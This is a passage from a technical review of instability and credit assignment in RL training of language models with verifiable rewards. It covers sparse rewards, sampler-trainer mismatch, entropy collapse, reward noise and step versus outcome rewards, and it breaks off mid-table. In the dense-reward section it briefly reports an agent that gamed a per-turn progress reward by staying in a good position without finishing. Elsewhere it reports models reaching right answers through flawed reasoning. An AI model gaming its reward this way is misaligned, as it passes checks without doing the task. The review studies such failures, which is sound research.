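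*Tev* (2026), a study of agents on long tasks, includes a more extreme case. With one method of building the training tasks, the trainer discarded 88% of the groups, and the model did not improve. The model also did not improve with a second method, so the discarded groups may not fully explain the lack of improvement.

Sparsity can also make updates noisy. Wei, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *ReDit*, recorded the gradient norm while training Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on GSM8K and MATH. They found many vanishing gradients (norm below 0.01) and many exploding ones (norm above 5). Uniform groups explain the vanishing gradients. Wei and colleagues attribute the exploding ones to rollouts that switch from failure to success and get very large advantages.

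That can only be part of the reason, because no advantage in a group of eight can exceed 2.65. A sparse reward also leaves few groups to average over, which may matter more. If a batch has 32 problems, each with a success rate of 1%, only two or three groups of eight will supply the entire update.

### When the sampler and the trainer disagree

Most training systems run the policy in two programs. A sampler, such as vLLM, generates rollouts quickly, and a trainer computes gradients. Both use the same weights, but they do the arithmetic in different orders. Computers round after each operation, so the order slightly changes the result, and the trainer gives each token a slightly different probability from the one the sampler used to choose it. This difference is called the *training-inference mismatch*.

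The policy gradient is an average over the policy's own rollouts, so it is biased if they come from the sampler's version of the policy, $\mu$, while the trainer computes gradients for its own version, $\pi$. *Importance sampling* removes the bias by weighting each rollout by the ratio of its two probabilities:

$$\nabla_\theta J=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mu}\left[\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\mu_\theta(y\mid x)}\,A(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\right]$$

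The ratio for a rollout is the product of its tokens' ratios, so small errors can build up. Dong, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Probing RLVR Training Instability through the Lens of Objective-Level Hacking*, trained a 30-billion-parameter model and found that the standard deviation of the token ratios rose from 0.014 to 0.027. If the errors on different tokens were independent, the ratio for an 8,000-token rollout would typically be off by a factor of about 3.6 at first and about 11 later. Such uneven weights make the corrected gradient very noisy, so trainers usually cap them, which brings back some of the bias.

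*Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) provides the clearest test of whether the mismatch causes collapse. It introduces VeXact, a sampler whose probabilities match the trainer's bit for bit. It trains Qwen3-30B-A3B using REINFORCE with one update per batch, and compares VeXact with vLLM while keeping everything else the same, including the reward.

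With vLLM, training went well until about step 280. The training reward then fell from 0.574 to 0.255, and the AIME 2024 score fell from 0.293 to 0.067. With VeXact, the same model kept improving, reaching a training reward of 0.753 and an AIME 2024 score of 0.534. A dense reward might have helped the vLLM run in some other way, but it would not have removed the cause of the collapse.

A smaller experiment shows how the mismatch harms training. During the first ten steps of training a 1.7-billion-parameter model on GSM8K, 17.3% of token probabilities in the sampler moved in the wrong direction, falling after a positive advantage or rising after a negative one, compared with none with VeXact.

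In *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16*, Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025) got a similar result by changing only the number format. Most trainers use BF16, a 16-bit format that covers a wide range of values with low precision. The next number it can represent after 1 is about 1.0078. In FP16, which has a narrower range, the next number is about 1.00098, so rounding errors are eight times smaller. Switching to FP16 made training more stable across several algorithms and model families, and in two training frameworks.

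The gains from FP16 came from better training, since precision made little difference to accuracy before any reinforcement learning. A 1.5-billion-parameter model at that stage scored 29.9% on AIME 2024 in BF16 and 30.9% in FP16, with up to 32,000 tokens per attempt. FP16 also avoids the extra computation that importance sampling needs in common implementations, which Qi and colleagues put at about 25% of training computation.

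### Why the mismatch grows

If the mismatch were only random rounding error, it should stay about the same size throughout training. Dong and colleagues wanted to know why it grows. They argue that the mismatch adds an unintended term to the objective, and that the policy then learns to increase that term. They call this *objective-level hacking*, by analogy with reward hacking, although here the checker makes no mistakes. Write $X_t$ for the contribution of token $t$ to GRPO's objective. The extra term is approximately

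$$\Delta J\approx\sum_t\mathrm{Cov}\left(X_t,\ \frac{\mu(y_t)}{\pi(y_t)}\right)$$

The policy can increase this covariance by favoring, in successful rollouts, tokens to which the sampler assigns a higher probability than the trainer does. This widens the mismatch, which strengthens the incentive to favor those tokens.

Dong and colleagues tested the idea on Qwen3-30B-A3B. Each step used 128 math problems with 16 rollouts each, followed by four updates. Capped importance sampling slowed the growth of the mismatch. Tighter clipping of individual tokens sped it up, even though clipping is meant to stabilize training. With a variant of GRPO that clips whole rollouts instead of single tokens, the mismatch did not grow abnormally.

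They then tried to make the mismatch grow again in that stable variant by multiplying the weight of every token with a probability below 10% by 1.2, 2 or 3. Even a factor of 1.2 made it grow, and larger factors made it grow faster. Setting the weight of those tokens to zero also made it grow. But the mismatch did not grow abnormally when each token got a random weight with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.2. Consistently overweighting or underweighting certain tokens was therefore what caused harm in these tests.

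Qwen3-30B-A3B is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only a few of its subnetworks for each token. A small rounding difference can change which subnetworks it uses, and this may be why such models are affected most. In a 7-billion-parameter model without this design, the standard deviation of the token ratios rose only from 0.0106 to 0.0108. *FP8-RL* (2026) lists a remedy specific to mixture-of-experts models, which is to record the subnetworks used during sampling and use the same ones during training. *Beyond Precision* (2026) also holds that the mismatch depends on how training has changed the weights, and proposes adjusting the learning rate over time.

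A rising mismatch may also be an early sign of trouble. In one of Dong and colleagues' experiments, it had clearly risen while entropy and gradient norm still looked normal. But they had deliberately distorted the token weights in these runs, which they already knew would raise the mismatch. The evidence would be stronger if the mismatch also rose first in many runs that collapsed on their own.

Still, the mismatch between the trainer and the sampler is worth monitoring, because a more common measure can miss the problem. In one of the VeXact comparisons, the estimated KL divergence between the new and old policies stayed nearly flat for 700 steps while the reward was already falling. The trainer had computed both sets of probabilities, so the estimate could not show a disagreement with the sampler.

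### Stale samples and the entropy surge

When a trainer makes several updates from one batch, the later updates use stale samples, which add a bias that is easy to confuse with the mismatch. In the VeXact experiments, the vLLM run with REINFORCE collapsed even though it made only one update per batch, so collapse does not require stale samples.

Stale samples alone also did not cause a collapse. In a GRPO experiment with several updates per batch and a 1.7-billion-parameter model, the training reward stayed around 0.93 with VeXact. With vLLM, it fell from about 0.87 to 0.40 over 650 steps, partly recovered, then dropped to almost zero after step 1,665. A policy earning 0.87 already succeeds often, so sparsity is unlikely to explain its decline.

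Stale samples may do more harm when clipping is loose. In *Diagnosing and Stabilizing RLVR Training through Entropy Dynamics*, YSS, Ren and colleagues (2026) made four updates per batch and deliberately chose clipping ranges that led to collapse. In their runs with Qwen3-4B, a token's probability could rise tenfold or fall by 90% before clipping stopped its contribution, whereas a common limit is 20% in either direction. Their experiments therefore show how a collapse unfolds, but not how often one happens under normal settings.

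They counted a run as collapsed if its reward fell below half its current value within 50 updates and stayed there for at least ten. This happened in all four combinations of model and dataset, each time with a sharp rise in entropy:

| Model and training data | Reward | Collapse begins around |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, questions about tables and text | Partial credit and format | Step 160 |
| Qwen3-4B, NuminaMath | Correct or not | Step 200 |
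| Gemma3-4B, NuminaMath | Correct or not | Step 360 |
| Gemma3-4B, MATH | Correct or not | Step 600 |

The run with the densest reward collapsed first. Its reward gave partial credit for overlap with the reference answer and added credit for correct formatting. The runs differ too much in task and settings to conclude that partial credit made training less stable, but it did not prevent the collapse.

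YSS and colleagues also intervened on entropy directly. For each token, they estimated how much its update would change the entropy of the policy's prediction at that point. When they removed the updates that would raise entropy most, all four runs stayed stable. When they also removed those that would lower it most, all four collapsed earlier than with no filter. On MATH, the collapse came at about step 250 instead of step 500 to 600. Stability therefore depended on which updates they removed, not just how many. This is good evidence that the rise in entropy helps cause the collapse, though it does not show what started the rise.

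### Supervised training that runs too long

Aphale and Liu describe a failure in which entropy falls. They trained Qwen2.5-Coder-3B on worked solutions to 5,000 programming problems and saved versions after different numbers of passes through the data. Each version then had 400 steps of GRPO, with a reward only for programs that passed every test. These are averages over three runs:

| Passes through the solutions | Entropy before GRPO | Pass@1 before GRPO | Best pass@10 during GRPO |
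|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.227 | 15.1% | 80.6% |
| 1.9 | 0.163 | 16.3% | 75.0% |
| 2.9 | 0.156 | 15.9% | 67.1% |
| 3.8 | 0.171 | 17.3% | 60.8% |
| 5.8 | 0.120 | 18.7% | 48.1% |

Developers often start reinforcement learning from the version with the highest pass@1. Here, that would have been the worst choice.

Aphale and Liu explain this with a cycle. Long supervised training lowers entropy, so the policy's eight attempts at a problem become nearly identical. Most groups are then uniform, so the gradient almost disappears and the policy stops learning. Meanwhile, leftover optimizer momentum and weight decay, which shrinks the weights a little at each step, make the policy slightly worse. In one run that started from the most heavily trained version, pass@1 fell from 8.5% at step 50 to 2.0% at step 200, and pass@10 fell from 52.7% to 17.6%.

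The cycle may explain why the policy got stuck, but it doesn't explain how the decline began. This version's pass@1 was 18.7% before GRPO, and at that rate the formula for uniform groups gives only about 19% uniform groups. By step 50, pass@1 had more than halved. Most groups were probably still producing updates during that time, so the updates themselves must have caused the early decline. Nearly identical attempts also don't lower the average success rate on their own. They only make all the attempts at a problem more likely to succeed or fail together.

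There are other reasons to doubt that the gradient vanished. Aphale and Liu measured pass@1 on 40 test problems, so they had to infer how many training groups were uniform. They had also selected training problems that an intermediate version solved in 1 to 14 of 16 attempts, which should have made mixed groups more common. Pass@10 also recovered to 33.1% by step 400, which would be surprising if the gradient had vanished.

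The same procedure did not damage DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B in this way. Its pass@1 before GRPO was between 35% and 41%, and its best pass@10 was between 86% and 89% however long the supervised training had lasted. This fits the idea that a policy avoids this damage while successes are common. But the DeepSeek model is also larger and comes from a different family, so its success rate may not be the only reason.

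Two attempted repairs failed. The first, a KL penalty of 0.01, lowered the best pass@10 of the most heavily trained version from 52.7% to 46.1%. The second, label smoothing, raises entropy by training the model to give every token a little probability. With it, pass@10 during GRPO never exceeded 21.4%, although Aphale and Liu report a pass@1 of 60% for the label-smoothed version before GRPO. A policy's pass@10 cannot be lower than its pass@1, so either the policy lost most of its ability before the first evaluation at step 50 or the two figures are not comparable.

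### Why entropy can fall in one run and rise in another

One of these studies links failure to low entropy, and the other links it to a sudden rise. Both can be right, because the same update rule can push entropy in either direction. For a sampled token $s$ with probability $p_s$ and advantage $A$, YSS and colleagues estimate the change in entropy as

$$\widehat{\Delta H}=-\eta\,\rho_s A\Big[c_s-\sum_j p_j c_j\Big],\qquad c_j=p_j\big(H(p)+\log p_j\big)$$

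Here $\eta$ is the learning rate, $\rho_s$ is the ratio of the token's new probability to its old one, and $H(p)$ is the current entropy. The sum runs over every possible next token, so the bracket compares the sampled token's $c$ with the average. Suppose there are only two possible next tokens, with probabilities of 90% and 10%. The bracket is about 0.040 for the likely token and −0.356 for the unlikely one. Reinforcing the likely token lowers entropy slightly, while reinforcing the unlikely one raises it by nine times as much. Penalizing either token has the opposite effect.

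The policy samples the likely token nine times as often, so the two effects cancel if both tokens have the same average advantage. Entropy falls when the policy's usual choices do better than its unusual ones, and rises when they do worse. The estimate treats each prediction separately, although in a real network an update for one prediction also affects others. Even so, its running total tracked the measured entropy fairly well before collapse, with correlations between 0.52 and 0.94.

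Dong and colleagues saw both patterns in the same 30-billion-parameter model. Entropy fell in a run with ordinary GRPO and rose sharply in runs where they gave unlikely tokens extra weight. The mismatch grew in both cases.

The two entropy studies also measured different things. Aphale and Liu measured the entropy of the model's prediction just before it began to answer, and recorded the lowest value among five problems during training. YSS and colleagues averaged entropy over all the tokens in sampled rollouts. A policy that always opens its answers the same way but becomes erratic later could therefore have low entropy by the first measure and high entropy by the second.

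The two patterns need opposite remedies. Rewarding higher entropy may help a policy whose attempts have become too similar, but it could speed up a collapse in a policy whose entropy is already rising.

### Direct comparisons of sparse and dense rewards

An experiment that changes only the reward should be the best test of whether sparsity causes instability. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran one in *Document Reconstruction Unlocks Scalable Long-Context RLVR*. They removed two, four, six or eight paragraphs from long documents and shuffled them, and the model had to put them back in order. The sparse reward was 1 for a perfect order and 0 for anything else. The dense reward was the fraction of paragraphs in the right place, as long as the answer used each one exactly once.

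With eight paragraphs, a random order is completely correct once in 40,320 attempts, but it puts one paragraph in the right place on average, for an average dense reward of 0.125. With two paragraphs, the sparse and dense rewards are identical because both paragraphs are right or both are wrong. Training began with two paragraphs and worked up to eight, so the rewards differed only in the later, harder stages.

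Xiao and colleagues then tested the models on RULER, a set of tasks that require finding and combining information in long texts. Llama-3.1-8B did about equally well after training with either reward, but Qwen2.5-7B did much worse with the sparse one. They hypothesize that the rarity of positive rewards made training unstable. They report smooth validation curves for Qwen's dense-reward run but none for its sparse-reward run, so the sparse run may have stalled, collapsed, or trained smoothly while learning something that did not help on RULER.

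Another of their results suggests that Qwen was sensitive to more than the reward. When they trained it on 5,000 documents, each with two missing paragraphs, its RULER score fell from 68.9 to 64.8. The dense and sparse rewards are the same in this case, so the difference between them cannot have caused the drop. The same training raised Llama's score from 58.8 to 64.0.

Other comparisons show smaller differences. *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) reports on models that had to disprove false mathematical statements by finding a counterexample. They succeeded 50.2% of the time with a dense reward and 49.7% with a sparse one. However, the model trained with the sparse reward declined to answer 10% of the time, compared with 2% for the model trained with the dense reward. Under the sparse reward, a wrong answer and no answer both earned zero, while the dense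 reward gave partial credit for trying. This difference in what the policy learned is not a form of instability.

*Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) reports more stable learning with a dense reward. The policy broke a claim into parts for a separate model to check. The dense reward depended on how confident that model was in the right verdict, while the sparse reward depended only on whether the verdict was right. The dense reward produced a smoother training curve and better final results. The final results are more useful evidence, because a reward that can take any value will usually give a smoother curve than one that is always 0 or 1, even if the policy improves in the same way.

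Dense rewards can also cause instability, and a step reward with too much weight can even make training collapse. One dense reward scheme in *Tev* gave the agent a reward at every turn based on its progress so far. The agent could keep collecting rewards by staying in a good position without finishing, and more rollouts ran out of space before submitting an answer. A different progress reward avoided this and raised the success rate by four percentage points over the sparse reward. Length can drift under sparse rewards too. Clay and colleagues penalized extra text in the movie-quote task to stop the model from rambling.

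### Adding noise to the reward

*Reward dithering* is based on the idea that the jump from 0 to 1 is itself a cause of instability. Wei and colleagues add a small random number to each reward before GRPO computes the advantages:

$$\tilde r_i=r_i+\epsilon_i,\qquad \mathbb{E}[\epsilon_i]=0$$

In the main experiments, the noise was either uniform between −0.05 and 0.05 or Gaussian with a standard deviation of about 0.03. Noise this small hardly affects a group with both correct and incorrect rollouts, but it determines the advantages in a group whose rollouts are all correct or all incorrect. If all eight rollouts fail, for example, their rewards differ only by the noise, and GRPO divides those differences by their standard deviation. The resulting advantages are about as large as in any other group, so the trainer reinforces some failed rollouts and penalizes others at random. These updates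 cancel on average, but each one still moves the policy.

Wei and colleagues report these accuracies for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the text datasets and the related vision model on Geometry3K:

| Dataset | Before training | GRPO | GRPO with Gaussian noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 84.9% | 89.1% | 90.8% |
| MATH | 39.0% | 48.0% | 52.6% |
| Geometry3K | 40.4% | 43.1% | 44.7% |

They also report that 1,000 steps with dithering did better than 9,000 steps without it. Dithering beat both gradient clipping and a method that avoids uniform groups. When the reward came from a trained model and could already take any value between 0 and 1, adding noise made no noticeable difference.

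The results are encouraging, but the theory behind them is weak. Wei and colleagues argue that noise helps by adding variance to the rewards, citing Razin and colleagues' bound, which shows that training can be slow when rewards vary little. That bound assumes an exact gradient and a fixed reward for each rollout. Fresh noise with a mean of zero doesn't change the exact gradient, so it cannot speed up that kind of training. If dithering works, it must be because the random updates themselves help, perhaps by leading the policy to sample more varied solutions.

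The experiments also leave the role of uniform groups unclear. Gaussian noise helped most at a standard deviation of about 0.03 and only a little at about 0.006. In a uniform group, GRPO rescales noise of both sizes to the same size, so they should have worked equally well if uniform groups were the main problem. On GSM8K, the reward also included points for formatting and for giving a whole number, so rollouts with wrong answers could have different scores even without added noise.

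Dithering also helped Llama and Mistral models on GSM8K, so the fact that Qwen models sometimes improve even with random rewards probably doesn't explain all the gains. A useful next experiment would leave the reward unchanged and add a similar amount of noise directly to the gradient. If that worked just as well, the reward's jump from 0 to 1 was probably not the problem.

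## Why one score for a whole solution may not be enough

Larger groups and added noise change how the rollouts in a group compare, but every step within a rollout still gets the same score, whatever it contributed. *Credit assignment* is the problem of working out how much each step contributed to the final result.

An exact definition uses the *value* of a partial solution $h$, written $V(h)$. This is the probability that the policy, continuing from $h$, reaches a correct answer. A step $s$ deserves credit equal to the change it makes:

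$$\mathrm{credit}(s)=V(h,s)-V(h)$$

A step that raises the chance of success from 30% to 60% deserves 0.3. A mistake that then makes success impossible deserves −0.6.

### Five good steps and a bad sixth

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Save the Good Prefix*, print two attempts at the following problem. A quadratic $f$ satisfies $f(1)=1$, $f(2)=3$ and $f(3)=2$. The equation $f(f(x))=x$ has four real solutions, and the task is to find the only one that is not an integer. The failed attempt goes like this:

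1. Write $f(x)=ax^2+bx+c$ and turn the three conditions into equations.
2. Solve for $a=-\tfrac32$.
3. Solve for $b=\tfrac{13}{2}$.
4. Solve for $c=-4$.
5. Write out $f(x)=-\tfrac32x^2+\tfrac{13}{2}x-4$.
6. Substitute $f$ into itself, find the result complicated, and claim that $f$ is "its own inverse up to some transformation".

The failed attempt then gives 5/3 as the answer without calculating it. Its first five steps are correct, but the claim in the sixth is false. Because the answer is wrong, the reward is 0 and GRPO makes all six steps less likely. The successful attempt starts with the same five steps, then solves $f(x)=x$ and reaches the right answer, 8/3, so GRPO makes those five steps more likely.

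On average, these updates favor steps that lead to success more often than the alternatives, because the mean reward over many rollouts that pass through a step approaches the value after that step. But the reward from any single rollout is noisy. If one way of starting a problem succeeds 30% of the time and another 25%, it takes about 640 rollouts of each before the expected difference is twice its standard error. A judge that could recognize the better start directly would need far fewer rollouts.

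A wrong argument can also reach the right answer. Suppose a rollout contains the false claim that $f(f(x))=x$ and $f(x)=x$ have the same solutions. In fact, 2 and 3 solve only the first equation. But the claim leads to 8/3, so the rollout gets the full reward. Liu and colleagues' successful attempt includes no explanation of why solving $f(x)=x$ is enough. It is enough because any solution of $f(x)=x$ also solves $f(f(x))=x$, so 8/3 must be the non-integer solution. The reward is the same whether the model relied on this valid reason or the false claim.

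Judging individual steps therefore has two separate aims. The first is to learn faster, by finding out which steps help without running hundreds of rollouts. The second is to get valid reasoning, which matters to anyone who has to check a solution or learn from it, even if accuracy stays the same.

The two motives can lead to opposite scores for the same step. The false claim about the two equations has a high value because it leads directly to the answer. Expanding $f(f(x))$ into a fourth-degree polynomial is correct, but its value may be low if the policy usually fails to complete the algebra correctly. A score based on value would then reward the false step and penalize the correct one.

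### Answer errors and reasoning errors

In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022), Uesato, Kushman and colleagues at DeepMind trained a 70-billion-parameter model on GSM8K's grade-school math problems and measured the two kinds of error separately. *Final-answer error* is the share of problems the model answers incorrectly. *Trace error* is the share of correct final answers whose solution contains at least one incorrect step. For each model, human raters checked 200 solutions that had correct answers.

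For answer-only training, the model wrote 96 solutions to each problem. The researchers kept solutions with the right answer, fine-tuned the model on them and repeated the process. The alternative was supervised fine-tuning on human-written solutions, which provides feedback on every step. At test time, each model again wrote 96 solutions, and either a majority vote or a reward model selected one:

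| Training | Selection | Answer error | Trace error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five examples in the prompt, then answer-only | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Supervised | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Supervised, then answer-only | Majority vote | 20.2% | 12.1% |
| Five examples in the prompt, then answer-only | Reward model trained on answers | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Supervised, then answer-only | Reward model trained on answers | 14.2% | 3.7% |
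| Supervised | Reward model trained on steps | 14.1% | 3.5% |

The first two rows have nearly the same answer error, but the trace error is much higher in the row without supervised solutions. Uesato and colleagues conclude that a low trace error requires either feedback on steps or a reward model that imitates such feedback.

In the third row, however, answer-only training after supervised training barely changed the trace error, so it did little damage to reasoning the model had already learned. Uesato and colleagues also give no trace error for the prompted model before answer-only training, so 19.8% could be an improvement. The measurements are also noisy, since the 19.8% would be 7.9% if both raters had to agree on a mistake and 31.7% if one was enough.

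Surprisingly, the scores from reward models trained on answer labels matched human judgments of the steps better than they matched those labels. Final answers can therefore reveal a good deal about steps, at least on simple problems.

A year later, OpenAI published *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023), the paper that people most often cite in favor of step-by-step feedback. The researchers kept the model that wrote the solutions fixed and compared reward models by how well they picked a correct solution from many samples. They did not use step-by-step feedback to train a policy with reinforcement learning.

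Human labelers labeled 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions, stopping at the first mistake in each. A reward model trained on these labels estimated the probability that each step was correct, and a solution's score was the product of these probabilities. The solutions it chose were correct for 78.2% of 500 problems from MATH. On recent science and mathematics exams, its choices were correct 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for a reward model trained on final answers and 61.3% for majority voting.

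The two large reward models had learned from different solutions, so Lightman and colleagues also ran a controlled comparison, training smaller models on the same solutions. The large step-trained model labeled either each step or the whole solution. Step labels gave better results than whole-solution labels at every dataset size. Whole-solution labels also worked better when they came from the large model than when they came from checking the final answer. Lightman and colleagues attribute this to solutions that reach the right answer through wrong reasoning, which answer checking marks as correct.

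This is good evidence that step labels produce a better judge. It is weaker evidence that they produce a better reward, because a policy in training can learn to exploit the judge's mistakes, while a fixed model cannot.

### Does answer-only training produce valid reasoning?

Later work has measured how often reasoning models reach right answers by faulty arguments. In *FAPO*, Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used Qwen3-32B to check solutions with correct answers from three models, and it found mistakes in 20% to 40% of them. When they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a reward based only on the final answer, its accuracy rose, but the share of its right answers that came from flawed solutions stayed near 30%.

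The problem also occurs in models that work with images. In one pass through the training data, *ContextRL* (2026) found that 8.9% of about 230,000 responses had the right answer but mistaken reasoning. That is roughly 15% of the responses with right answers.

*Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) also reports a gap in pass@k. A 4-billion-parameter model rewarded for correct answers kept solving more AIME 2024 problems as it got more attempts. When the reasoning also had to be correct, the number of solved problems was much lower and leveled off near 64 attempts.

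*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* uses a similar measure, CoT-Pass@K, which counts an attempt only if both the reasoning and the answer are correct. It reaches the more favorable conclusion that answer-only training does promote correct reasoning.

Both conclusions can be true. Suppose accuracy rises from 40% to 70%, the share of correct rollouts with unsound reasoning stays at 30%, and sound reasoning always gives the right answer. Sound rollouts then rise from 28% to 49% of all rollouts, which is a real improvement in reasoning. But unsound rollouts with right answers also rise, from 12% to 21%, even though fewer rollouts are unsound. The policy has become better at reaching right answers through unsound reasoning, which now succeeds 41% of the time instead of 17%. The theorem described earlier leaves out this second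 change because it treats the success rate of unsound reasoning as fixed.

Ding and colleagues also tried penalizing flawed solutions. A sound solution with the right answer received 1, a flawed one with the right answer received 0, and a wrong answer received −1. Because GRPO subtracts the group's mean, a flawed solution gets a positive advantage while failures outnumber sound solutions, and a negative one once sound solutions outnumber failures. They chose this scheme because treating flawed solutions as failures from the start had slowed early progress in a previous trial.

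With a 32-billion-parameter model, the penalty raised accuracy on AIME 2024 from 38.9% to 42.4% and cut the share of right answers with flawed solutions from 15.5% to 7.1%. On GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test, that share fell only from 45.7% to 42.0%. In a manual check of 20 right answers per model on each test, the number with flawed solutions fell from four to two on AIME and from ten to seven on GPQA. Those samples are tiny, but guessing on multiple-choice questions would produce this kind of difference between the tests.

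Reasoning can also be correct but irrelevant to the answer. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, tested for this by cutting the chain of thought short. Let $p_k$ be the probability that the model gives its original answer after only the first $k$ of $T$ reasoning tokens. Their measure of causal importance is

$$\mathrm{CIR}=\frac1T\sum_{k=1}^{T}\mathrm{JS}(p_k,p_T)$$

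where JS, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures how much the two probabilities differ. A score near zero means that the model had effectively settled on its answer before it began to reason. A second measure, sufficiency, tests whether another model reads the same answer from the reasoning alone as it does when it can also see the question.

Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on 40 kinds of puzzle with answer-only rewards. The causal importance of the model's reasoning fell on 19 of them, and its sufficiency fell on 17. Both measures rose reliably only where accuracy improved by more than 50 percentage points. Where both ended up low, training the model to answer without reasoning worked about as well. A small amount of supervised training beforehand raised both measures. Adding them to the reward also raised them and left accuracy about the same.

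These results suggest that answer-only training favors valid reasoning when the answer is hard to reach without it. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Cong and colleagues, 2026) supports this with a different task, in which models were trained to judge whether a solution was correct and rewarded only for the overall verdict. One 4-billion-parameter model also became better at finding the first wrong step, and its ProcessBench score rose from 63.8 to 77.7.

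Fan and colleagues expect the effect to be weaker when a model can guess the verdict, or when the correctness of the steps does not determine it. The same model improved less on records of agents using tools, from 42.5% to 45.0%.

Whether a single score is enough also depends on the starting model. *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) proves that feedback on the final answer leads a model to the correct intermediate steps if those steps make a right answer sufficiently more likely. A poor starting model may make mistakes after correct steps so often that those steps barely improve its chance of a right answer, and training can then settle on wrong steps.

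### Three theorems and their premises

The argument that step rewards speed up learning has four premises:

1. A correctness reward teaches the policy something only after it samples a complete correct solution.
2. The chance of sampling one falls exponentially with the number of steps.
3. A judge can tell how far a failed solution was correct.
4. A policy that has learned the early steps reaches the later ones more often, and so gets more practice at them.

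If all four conditions hold, the number of rollouts needed grows exponentially with solution length under a correctness reward, but only about linearly when correct beginnings also earn a reward.

Liu and colleagues prove a version of this for a tree with $H$ steps, two choices at each step and a single correct path. The policy starts by choosing at random, so its first success takes $2^H$ rollouts on average. They show that learning from a sparse reward takes at least on the order of $2^H/H$ rollouts, while learning from a reward for the correct beginning of each failed attempt takes about $H$, ignoring logarithmic factors. For 20 steps, $2^H/H$ is about 52,000.

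This result depends on the policy starting out random, but a language model has already learned a great deal of mathematics. If the policy gets each of $H$ steps right with probability $q$, the first success takes about $q^{-H}$ rollouts. For 20 steps, that is about a million rollouts when $q$ is 50%, eight when $q$ is 90% and three when $q$ is 95%. Most problems also have more than one correct solution, and a language model can apply what it learns on one problem to another. The third premise is also too generous, because the proof assumes a judge that never makes mistakes. The exponential gap is therefore most relevant to problems that the policy almost never solves.

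Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, reach what looks like the opposite conclusion. They start from a fixed dataset of $n$ attempts, each with only a total reward. Their method finds the step rewards whose sums best match those totals, then passes them to an algorithm that needs rewards for steps. For any policy, the error in its estimated performance is at most of the order of

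$$H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C\,\log(|\mathcal R|/\delta)}{n}}$$

Here $|\mathcal R|$ is the number of candidate reward functions, and $\delta$ is the allowed probability that the bound fails. The coverage term $C$ is the largest ratio, over state-action pairs, between how often the policy takes that action in that state and how often that pair appears in the dataset. If $C$ is moderate, total rewards are no harder to learn from than step rewards, up to a factor that is a power of the length.

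This result depends on good coverage, which is hard to get with language models. The state is the entire text so far, so once two solutions differ by a word, they never share a state again. Covering every state therefore means covering every complete solution. In Liu and colleagues' tree, if the data comes from random choices and the target policy always follows the correct path, $C$ is $2^H$. The theorem still holds, but its guarantee is useless for long solutions.

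Step labels would not fix such a dataset either. Only one random attempt in a thousand gets the first ten steps right, so the data contains few useful examples of later steps, however accurate the labels are. Step rewards help in the tree because the policy draws new samples as it improves, as the fourth premise states, so later attempts start from better beginnings. The two theorems are therefore compatible.

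Jia and colleagues also assume that the total reward is a sum of step rewards. For reasoning in which every step has to be right, a product is more natural. *The Critical Horizon* (Emadi, 2026) gives the example of 100 steps that are each 99% reliable. On average 99 are correct, but the chance that all of them are is about 37%. A policy that maximizes the sum can therefore produce wrong solutions in which most steps are correct. A correctness reward can be written as a sum by assigning all of it to the last step, but then feedback on the other steps adds nothing.

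The third theorem, from *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025), covers a learner that gathers its own data. The amount of data the paper's algorithm needs grows with the cube of the length and with another measure of coverage, which is also $2^H$ in the two-choice tree if the learner considers every possible policy. The algorithm systematically explores whatever could still turn out to be best, which GRPO does not do.

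Chen and colleagues also prove that outcome feedback can be exponentially worse than feedback on each step. Their example has only two steps, so length is not the cause. The reward depends on $d$ unknown quantities through a generalized linear function, which is a linear function passed through a fixed curve. The number of samples needed grows with $d^2$ when the learner sees each step's reward, but exponentially in $d$ when it sees only the total, because adding the two rewards hides their simple individual structure. Outcome feedback therefore has no general guarantee without further assumptions about the reward. It is not known whether mathematical reasoning resembles this example.

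Of the three settings, Liu and colleagues' tree is closest in structure to a language model's, because each partial solution has exactly one history and the policy gathers new data as it learns. Its least realistic part is the exponential size of the benefit.

Emadi adds a limit on credit assignment itself. In this model, each later step blurs the difference between a good and a bad earlier step by a factor $\eta$. With $n$ samples and an initial difference of strength $\Delta^2$, final results provide reliable information only about steps within roughly this distance of the end:

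$$H_{\mathrm{crit}}\approx\frac{\ln(n\Delta^2)}{\ln(1/\eta)}$$

With 10,000 samples and $\Delta^2=0.2$, the limit is 47 steps when $\eta$ is 0.85 and 72 when it is 0.90. Taking more samples extends the limit slowly because $n$ appears inside a logarithm. The result assumes that a compact summary of the current state determines what happens next. A language model can reread its whole chain of thought, so an early mistake may affect the outcome for longer than the formula implies.

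### Keeping the good part of a failed solution

Liu and colleagues turned the idea behind their theorem into a training method, Verifiable Prefix Policy Optimization. It works like this:

1. The prompt tells the policy to number its steps.
2. If the answer is wrong, a process reward model, which is a trained model that scores individual steps, looks for the first mistake. The method takes this to be the first step with a score below 0.8.
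3. The steps before the mistake form the *good prefix*. The method removes a short piece from its end and assigns a reward of 0.5 to the rest.
4. Tokens in correct solutions have a reward of 1, and all remaining tokens in failed solutions have 0. The method averages these rewards over each rollout, then subtracts the group's mean from the reward of every token. It does not divide by the standard deviation.

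Suppose eight rollouts are equally long and the rewarded prefix covers a third of each failed one. The advantages are then:

| Correct rollouts out of 8 | Correct solution | Rewarded prefix of a failed solution | Rest of a failed solution |
|---|---|---|---|
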